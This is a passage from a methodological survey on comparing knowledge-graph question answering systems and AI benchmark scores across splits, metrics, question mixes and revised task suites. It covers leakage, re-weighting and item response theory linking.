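GAPD scores higher than Claude, TIARA and KBQA-R1 at every level on both metrics, so it would lead them under any mix. Its scores also vary less between levels, so its average changes by only 4 points across the three mixes in the table.

GAPD starts from the same training method as KBQA-R1. In that method, the model makes several attempts at a question, and training reinforces the attempts that end with better answers. This treats all the steps of an attempt alike, including a good first step that a later mistake spoiled. GAPD adds guidance for individual steps. It converts the reference logical form into a sequence of actions, finds the point in that sequence that matches the entities the model has reached, and adds the next correct action to the prompt as a hint. For each token the model wrote, it then calculates

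```
guidance = log p(token | prompt with hint) − log p(token | prompt without hint)
```

Positive guidance makes the token more likely in future, and negative guidance makes it less likely. The hints are only for training.

GAPD's exact match is higher than KBQA-R1's by 2.8 points on i.i.d. questions, 4.4 on compositional questions and 4.2 on zero-shot questions. Both systems use the same base model, interface and initial training. The larger gains on compositional and zero-shot questions are good evidence that GAPD's extra guidance improved generalisation within GrailQA, because the gain should have been largest on i.i.d. questions if the guidance had only helped the model memorise training patterns.

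Li and colleagues list one system, EoG, with a slightly higher overall F1 than GAPD (90.6 against 89.5). EoG is also built on Llama 3.1 8B, but without scores by level, we cannot tell whether it would stay ahead on a different mix of questions. Their own system, OpCredit, scores 84.3. They warn that the comparison may be unfair, because EoG learned from another model's demonstrations and GAPD from reference logical forms. OpCredit used only the benchmark's training data and the graph, and the correct answers guided its reinforcement learning.

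### Why rows in the same table may not be comparable

*KBQA-R1* and Chen and colleagues give their systems the correct Freebase entities for the names in each question, whereas TIARA has to find them itself. Results for RNG-KBQA, another fine-tuned system from 2022, suggest how much this matters. Sun and colleagues list its F1 on zero-shot development questions as 74.7. When Dutt and colleagues supplied the correct entities, it scored 86.0 on zero-shot questions. Most of that 11-point difference probably comes from the entities. The higher score is 4 points above Claude's 81.9, so Claude's small advantage over older systems on zero-shot questions may come entirely from being given the correct entities.

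**Interface.** A prompted model's score depends heavily on its tools. *KBQA-R1* tested the same four models on the same questions with a simpler setup, in which they wrote SPARQL queries directly and read the results:

| Model | GrailQA F1, direct SPARQL | GrailQA F1, step-by-step interface |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5 | 63.8 | 70.2 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 62.3 | 73.9 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 65.6 | 73.5 |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 65.4 | 76.3 |

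The interface added 6 to 12 points and changed the models' ranking, so Claude's 76.3 is a score for Claude with one particular set of tools.

*PPoGA* (Jeon, Cho and Shu, 2026) lists TIARA at 87.8, 69.2 and 68.0 on the three levels, while Sun and colleagues list 88.4, 66.4 and 73.3. One set of scores probably comes from the hidden test set and the other from the development set, whose questions developers can use to tune their systems. With the *PPoGA* figures, Claude's lead on the QALD-9* mix would be 4 points instead of 1.

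Fine-tuned systems usually answer all 6,763 GrailQA development questions, but Chen and colleagues used 600, Cui and colleagues used 1,000, and Sun and colleagues used only 200 for the prompted models. A sample may have a different question mix from the full set. If the 200 questions had had the same mix as GrailQA's test set, Claude's exact match would have been 70.8 instead of 72.0.

**Metrics.** "Exact match" has a third meaning in some of these papers. Chen and colleagues count a question as an exact match if at least one predicted answer is correct. This is how their exact match on GrailQA (83.7) can be higher than their F1 (80.5). If the whole answer set had to be right, exact match couldn't exceed F1, because every exactly matched question would also have an F1 of 1. Jeon and colleagues use the term for Hits@1. They compare their system's Hits@1 of 78.9 with TIARA's 73.0, which was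 probably measured by a stricter standard.

The choice of metric can make two systems look nearly equal or far apart. When both use Llama 3.1 8B, EoG leads OpCredit by 0.8 points on Hits@1 (92.1 to 91.3) but by 6.3 points on F1. OpCredit finds a correct answer almost as often as EoG, but its full answer sets are less accurate.

Scores can change meaning when one paper copies them from another. Three results for language models without a graph, 29.4, 28.1 and 29.6, appear as F1 in Chen and colleagues' table and as Hits@1 in Jeon and colleagues' table. Three papers report a WebQSP F1 of 57.8 for KBQA-o1, an earlier agent. Chen and colleagues attribute that score to a version based on Qwen2.5-7B, while the other two papers attribute it to one based on Llama 3.1 8B. Li and colleagues give 59.8 for the Llama version. The 2-point difference is small, but new systems often claim improvements of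 about that size.

### Evaluation problems across 98 systems

Copying was already common before prompted models arrived. *Knowledge Graph Question Answering Leaderboard* (Perevalov, Yan and colleagues, 2022) collected results for 98 systems from 100 papers, concentrating on LC-QuAD, LC-QuAD 2.0, QALD-8 and QALD-9. Jiang and Usbeck, who also worked on this survey, re-split three of those four datasets the same year.

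When several papers gave a score for the same system and benchmark, the scores usually agreed closely, mainly because the papers repeated the original figure. Perevalov and colleagues found no evidence that researchers had tried to reproduce these figures, except for WDAqua-core, which had a public demo that others could run. For one version of WDAqua-core, one paper copied an F1 of 38.7 on QALD-8, and another reported 33.0 from running the system. The demo may have changed, so the lower score does not prove the original wrong.

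Such a check was difficult for most systems. Only 24 of the 98 had a link to their code, and 16 had a link to a demo or online service, of which 8 still worked. This also limits re-splitting, because a researcher who cannot run an old system cannot find out how it would do on a new split, and its published average is not enough to calculate the effect of a new question mix.

Perevalov and colleagues also found that 72% of the papers left out results from systems that had come out at least a year earlier. Some authors may have overlooked these results, and others may have omitted stronger competitors. Either way, the top system in a paper's table may not have been the best one known.

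Among public rankings, the website NLP-progress had not updated its information on the field for three years, and Papers with Code had only one result each for LC-QuAD 2.0 and QALD-9, both for a different task. Perevalov and colleagues therefore started an open leaderboard on GitHub and asked other researchers to contribute. A shared list makes missing systems easier to notice, but copied scores are comparable only if the list also records the split, the metric and the help each system received.

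### Leakage between benchmarks

Overlap between two benchmarks can also raise a system's score, even if each has a clean split. ComplexWebQuestions was built from WebQSP, and its 2018 repartition did not follow WebQSP's split. A training question in one may therefore be a longer or shorter version of a test question in the other, so a developer who trains one model on both has to check for such pairs.

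For OpCredit, Li and colleagues combined the two training sets and removed every question that shared an original source question with any evaluation question. They also removed questions without answers or starting entities. Together, these removals reduced the set by 11%, from 30,710 questions to 27,237.

That is less than we would expect if the two splits were independent. About 35% of WebQSP's questions are in its test set, so roughly 35% of the ComplexWebQuestions training data, or 9,600 questions, should share a source with a WebQSP test question. Either the splits are more closely aligned than chance would produce, or the filter missed some related pairs.

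This overlap also complicates tests of transfer. Cui and colleagues trained their retriever on one of the two benchmarks and tested the full system on the other. With GPT-4o mini as the language model, the system gave at least one correct answer to 88.6% of WebQSP questions after training on ComplexWebQuestions, and to 89.4% after training on WebQSP itself. They present this as evidence of generalisation and suggest that ComplexWebQuestions' larger size helped. Shared source questions could have helped too. Removing them from training and repeating the test would separate the two explanations.

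## Comparing systems across an old and a new split

When a system scores lower on a new split, a few more scores can often narrow down the reason. Chance alone may explain a fall smaller than about two standard errors, so it is the first thing to rule out. For larger falls, the table gives the most likely cause of each pattern of scores and a check that could show the diagnosis is wrong.

| Pattern | Likeliest cause | Next check |
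|---|---|---|
| The overall score falls, but scores within levels hold | Changed question mix | Weight the old level scores by the new mix and see whether they reproduce the new overall score |
| The trained system falls, but a control system does not | Leakage in the old split | Put the related questions back into training and see whether the score recovers |
| Both fall by similar amounts | Harder or faulty questions | Recheck a sample of reference answers, and have people answer questions from both test sets |
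| The i.i.d. score falls too | Less training data, or an unlucky retraining | Retrain with several random seeds, and retrain on the old training set cut to the new size |
| One level's score stays low, although a control does about as well there as on i.i.d. questions | A real gap in generalisation | Repeat with another random split, and test the parts of the failed questions separately |

Several of these can happen at once, so every row is worth checking even after one fits. For example, a lower i.i.d. score can also mean that the old i.i.d. questions had near-copies in training. Cutting the old training set at random helps to distinguish this leakage from a lack of training data. If the questions come in large families, a random cut leaves most test questions with a related question in training, so a score that stays high after the cut points to leakage.

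The second and fifth rows often describe the same event. A system that relied on leaked questions for its high score on the old split loses points when those questions no longer appear in training, and its new score is low because it generalises poorly to unfamiliar questions.

The fifth row also needs enough questions in each group. A test needs about 400 per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point gap when a system scores around 50%. The original LC-QuAD test set had seven zero-shot questions.

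### Why the two scores cannot be subtracted

A different problem arises when one system has a score only on the old split and another only on the new one. Suppose system C scored 74.4 on the old split and system D scored 59.4 on the new one. The 15-point difference combines two quantities:

```
C(old) − D(new) = [C(old) − C(new)] + [C(new) − D(new)]
```

The second bracket is the comparison we want. The first is the number of points C would lose on the new split, which we can only learn by running C there. Another system's loss is a poor substitute, since on ComplexWebQuestions the trained reader lost 23.9 points and the control only 1.4.

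The same mistake is easy to make with current rankings of language models. In January 2026, the company Artificial Analysis replaced some of the tests in its Intelligence Index, and the top score dropped from 73 to 50, according to The Decoder's *New Artificial Analysis benchmark*. GPT-5.2 earned that 50 at its highest reasoning setting. Aigazine lists the same model at 67 on the old version, at its medium setting. A reader who compared the two scores directly would wrongly conclude that GPT-5.2 does 17 points better when it reasons less.

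### What can be done with the available information

Overall scores alone support few conclusions, even if the benchmark's builders publish both question mixes. Suppose the mix was 70/20/10 (i.i.d., compositional, zero-shot) on the old split and is 20/30/50 on the new one. C could have scored 74.4 on the old split by correctly answering every i.i.d. question, 22% of the compositional ones and no zero-shot ones. With the same accuracy at each level, it would score 26.6 on the new split. But it could also have scored 74.4 by correctly answering 63% of the i.i.d. questions and all the others, in which case it would score 92.7 on the new split.

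An analyst with only an overall score therefore has to assume something about the rest. METR, an organisation that measures what AI agents can do on their own, faced this problem in *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), which estimates the length of task at which an agent succeeds half the time. That estimate also depends on how quickly success declines as tasks get longer. When a benchmark had scores for subsets, such as easy, medium and hard questions, METR estimated both quantities. When a benchmark had only an overall score, METR assumed that the rate of decline equalled the average on METR's own tasks.

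Scores by level are enough to restate both systems' results on a common mix of questions, as shown in the next part. With each system's answers to individual questions, an analyst can also regroup the questions by any property, such as the number of steps, and compare the systems on questions that both test sets contain. Jiang and Usbeck's re-split ignored the old division, so about a fifth of the new LC-QuAD test set, or some 210 questions, should also have been in the old test set. Neither system trained on these. If the two systems get different results on 30% of them, the standard error of the difference between their scores on these questions is about 3.8 points. Each system trained on a different part of the benchmark, so the difference may still come partly from the training sets rather than the systems themselves.

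Saved answers also allow some corrections without rerunning the models. The research group Epoch AI runs FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In January 2026, it found faults in two problems in the hardest tier. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* explains that one fault was in the grading program, so Epoch AI could regrade old answers. The other was in the problem statement, so models had to attempt the problem again. Epoch AI reran only the models that had scored above 10%, so weaker models had no chance to gain the point.

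Researchers rarely publish each system's answers to individual questions. *Every Eval Ever* (2026) introduces a common format and a shared repository for evaluation results, including these answers.

Anyone who can retrain the systems should run both on the new split with several random seeds. This shows which system is better on that split without restating any scores. Also running both on the old split, along with a control, helps explain why the scores changed.

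### Restating two systems on a common mix

Suppose both papers report scores by level, and each test set has 1,000 questions:

| System | i.i.d. (questions) | Compositional (questions) | Zero-shot (questions) | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C, old split | 86 (700) | 52 (200) | 38 (100) | 74.4 |
| D, new split | 80 (200) | 58 (300) | 52 (500) | 59.4 |

With equal weight for each level, C scores (86 + 52 + 38)/3 = 58.7 and D scores (80 + 58 + 52)/3 = 63.3. D now leads by 4.7 points. For weights wₖ, the standard error of the lead is

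```
SE(lead) = √( Σ wₖ² (SE_C,k² + SE_D,k²) )
```

The usual formula for a proportion gives standard errors of 1.3, 3.5 and 4.9 points for C's three scores and 2.8, 2.8 and 2.2 for D's. With weights of one third, the standard error of the lead is 2.6 points, and the 95% interval runs from 0.3 points behind to 9.7 ahead. The same calculation works for any mix:

| Common mix | C | D | D's lead | 95% interval |
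|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old split (70/20/10) | 74.4 | 72.8 | −1.6 | −6.3 to 3.1 |
| Equal weights | 58.7 | 63.3 | 4.7 | −0.3 to 9.7 |
| New split (20/30/50) | 51.8 | 59.4 | 7.6 | 1.6 to 13.6 |

C's apparent 15-point lead over D has disappeared. On the old mix, their scores are too close to tell which is better, and on the new mix D is probably better. The interval is widest for the new mix because C's zero-shot score, which gets half the weight, comes from only 100 questions.

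This method assumes that C would keep its level scores after retraining on the new split, and that the questions within each level are equally hard in both test sets. It also keeps any score gains from leakage. If near-copies in training accounted for 10 of C's 86 points on i.i.d. questions, D's true lead with equal weights would be 8.0 points instead of 4.7.

### Who should choose the mix?

C is 6 points better than D on i.i.d. questions, but D is 6 and 14 points better at the other two levels, so which system ranks first depends on the question mix. If the non-i.i.d. questions are divided evenly between those two levels, C ranks first only when more than 62.5% of all questions are i.i.d.

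One option is to match the mix of questions that users will ask. The score then estimates how often the system will answer its users correctly, which is what a deployer needs to know. A company whose staff keep asking the same few kinds of question has little reason to care about zero-shot performance. But developers often don't know the mix before launch, and records of past questions may be misleading because people stop asking for things that an old system couldn't do. If nearly all questions are familiar, the average also reveals almost nothing about performance on the rare unfamiliar ones, even when mistakes on those are serious.

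Equal weights require no data about users and keep poor performance on any one level visible. They suit a researcher who wants to know whether a method generalises. However, the overall score then depends on how the levels are defined. Splitting the zero-shot level into questions with one new relation and questions with several would raise its total weight from a third to a half, even though the questions are the same. Equal weights can also give a large share of the score to a few questions if a level is small.

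Publishers of rankings also change how they weight categories. Artificial Analysis's methodology page lists equal weights of 25% for its four categories in January 2026. In June, the company raised the weight of agentic tasks, in which a model uses tools over many steps, to 34% and cut the weight of general knowledge and related skills to 18%. In October, it returned to 25% each.

Benchmark builders should probably fix a default question mix before they see any results, because a developer who picks the mix after seeing the scores can usually find one that favors their system. Builders should probably also require everyone to report scores by level, so that users can apply their own weights.

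### Linking through shared questions or shared systems

Re-weighting requires levels that mean the same thing in both test sets. Item response theory instead estimates how hard each question is from the answers. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, it comes from educational testing, where it makes it possible to compare students who took different exams. The common two-parameter version is

```
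P(system j answers question i correctly) = 1 / (1 + exp(−aᵢ(θⱼ − bᵢ)))
```

Here θⱼ is the system's ability and bᵢ is the question's difficulty. When they are equal, the system has a 50% chance of answering correctly. The discrimination aᵢ is how sharply that chance rises with ability. A program estimates these values together from a table of right and wrong answers. The table can have gaps, as long as some systems answered questions from both test sets or the test sets share some questions. Either overlap puts the two sets on one scale, which is called linking.

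*Building an Evaluation Scale using Item Response Theory* (2016) introduced item response theory to language processing and pointed out that questions every system gets right, or every system gets wrong, provide no useful information about performance. In *Evaluation Examples Are Not Equally Informative* (2021), Rodriguez and colleagues applied the two-parameter model to question-answering leaderboards and, as *Comparing Test Sets with Item Response Theory* (2021) notes, used it to find annotation errors. A question that strong systems miss more often than weak ones has negative discrimination, and a wrong reference answer is a likely reason. *The Scaling Law of Evaluation Failure* (2026) argues that simple averages fail when each system has answered only some of the questions and their difficulty varies a lot, the situation that linking addresses.

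Most published results are averages, not individual answers. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, therefore treated each benchmark as one large question:

```
score(m, b) = σ(αᵦ(Cₘ − Dᵦ)),   where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x))
```

Cₘ is the capability of model m, Dᵦ is the difficulty of benchmark b, and αᵦ is the benchmark's slope. The formula was fitted to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, leaving out models with scores on three or fewer benchmarks. The scale has no natural zero or unit, so one benchmark's difficulty was set to 0 and its slope to 1. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the predictions accounted for 81% of the variation in scores on average.

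An old and a new split could enter such a fit as two benchmarks. The fit could then use the systems with scores on both to estimate how much harder the new split is, and the formula could predict how the remaining systems would do. But questions that appear in both splits would count twice. Ho and colleagues acknowledge this weakness, noting that arbitrarily dividing any benchmark into two similar halves roughly doubles its weight.

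### When linking fails

Linking assumes that a question is equally hard for all systems of the same ability. Leakage breaks this assumption because it makes a question easy only for systems that trained on a related question.

ComplexWebQuestions provides a test, since Talmor and Berant ran both of their readers on both versions. Pretend that only the SQuAD reader had a score on version 1.1, and use it to predict the trained reader's score, with a slope of 1 for both versions:

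```
SQuAD reader      29.0 → 27.6    version 1.1 is harder by 0.07 units
trained reader    55.0 → 53.3    predicted
                  55.0 → 31.1    actual
```

The prediction is 22 points too high. The SQuAD reader never benefited from the leak, so its scores reflect only the small change in difficulty. Using the trained reader as the link also fails, because it makes the new version seem much harder than it is, and the SQuAD reader's predicted score is then 13.1 instead of 27.6. Shared systems are a safe link only if they benefited from the leak about as much as the systems whose scores they are used to predict.

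Leakage is harder to detect in a large collection of benchmarks. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, placed 782 models on one scale, using ten older benchmarks as anchors to connect different generations of models. One of his tests, which could be run on nine of the anchors, checked whether models with the same estimated ability but different release dates scored differently. On six anchors they did, as would be expected if some models had trained on the questions. This doesn't prove leakage, because developers themselves reported 40% of the scores on the anchors, compared with 19% on the other benchmarks, and they may test their models under more favourable conditions.

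Removing the six suspect anchors left the ranking almost unchanged, with a rank correlation of 0.998, but it did change the distances between models. Zhu used those distances to estimate how fast AI prices fall after adjusting for quality. Without the six anchors, the part of the fall due to better models shrank to about half under two of his three ways of handling measurement error. Under the third, the change was too uncertain to interpret. A linked scale may therefore be good enough to establish that D ranks above C, but not that D's lead has doubled.

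Giving each system a single ability number is a further weakness, especially for re-splits. C and D have different strengths, so no single value of θ can describe how either one does at every level. Ho and colleagues found similar mismatches. Several Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse than predicted on one with images, while Gemini models did the reverse. A test that nearly every system fails is also hard to place on the scale, and Ho and colleagues think they overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks for this reason.

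### How one index changed its tasks

METR's "time horizon" estimates the length of task an agent can complete, measured by how long a human expert needs. In January 2026, *Time Horizon 1.1* replaced the original suite of 170 tasks with one of 228. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, mostly to include more long tasks and to fix confusing or faulty ones.

It re-estimated 14 of the 33 models from the old version. Some of the others were no longer available, some would have needed major changes to the software that runs them, and some had been too weak at release to affect the trend. METR published the old and new estimates side by side:

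| Model | Old tasks (minutes) | New tasks (minutes) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 | 101 | +18% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 173 | not yet estimated | – |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

Comparing the latest figure for each model would have ranked GPT-5 (214) above GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (173), although the newer model led on the old tasks. METR added a new estimate for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max within days.

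The estimates are uncertain, and most of the new ones are within the old confidence intervals. But the estimates went down for older models and up for newer ones, which shortened the estimated doubling time of horizons for models since 2023 from 165 days to 131. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different distribution of difficulty, so the index now measures something slightly different.

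METR had also moved to new testing software, which could have caused some of the change. It ran five models on the old tasks with both the old and new software, and two of them, GPT-4o and o3, did significantly better with the old. On the new tasks, three models had nearly the same time horizons with either. METR concluded that the software accounted for only a small share of the changes. To extend the trend back to 2019, it kept the old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 and labelled them as old. METR's web page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* offers both versions.

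When Epoch AI corrected FrontierMath in June 2026, it also left the old scores online under the label "v1, old". Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that an audit had found errors in 42% of the problems. Epoch AI corrected 135 problems across all tiers and removed 12. According to backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, Epoch AI ran a selection of notable models on the new version, and scores rose while rankings stayed broadly similar.

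Epoch AI's combined capability index still includes models that have only an old score. According to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*, the index rescales these scores so that the highest achievable one becomes 100%. With an error rate of 43% in the three easier tiers, a score of 40% becomes 70%. This assumes that no model gets credit on a faulty problem. If a model has both scores, the index uses only the new one, so the shared problems do not count twice for that model.

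Artificial Analysis follows a different policy for its Intelligence Index. After a smaller update in August 2026, it moved all its published results to the new version, so the newsletter datamager had to recover earlier leaderboards from the Internet Archive to compare versions. After a larger revision in October, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that the gap between the best model and the best open-weights model had widened from 3 points to 12. The new tests probably explain most of that increase. The index counts a model as open-weights if its developer has released it, or plans to release it, for anyone to download. The 12-point figure is for Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights were not yet out, and the best model that people could already download was 26 points behind. The company launched a separate Progress Index on the same day for comparisons over time.
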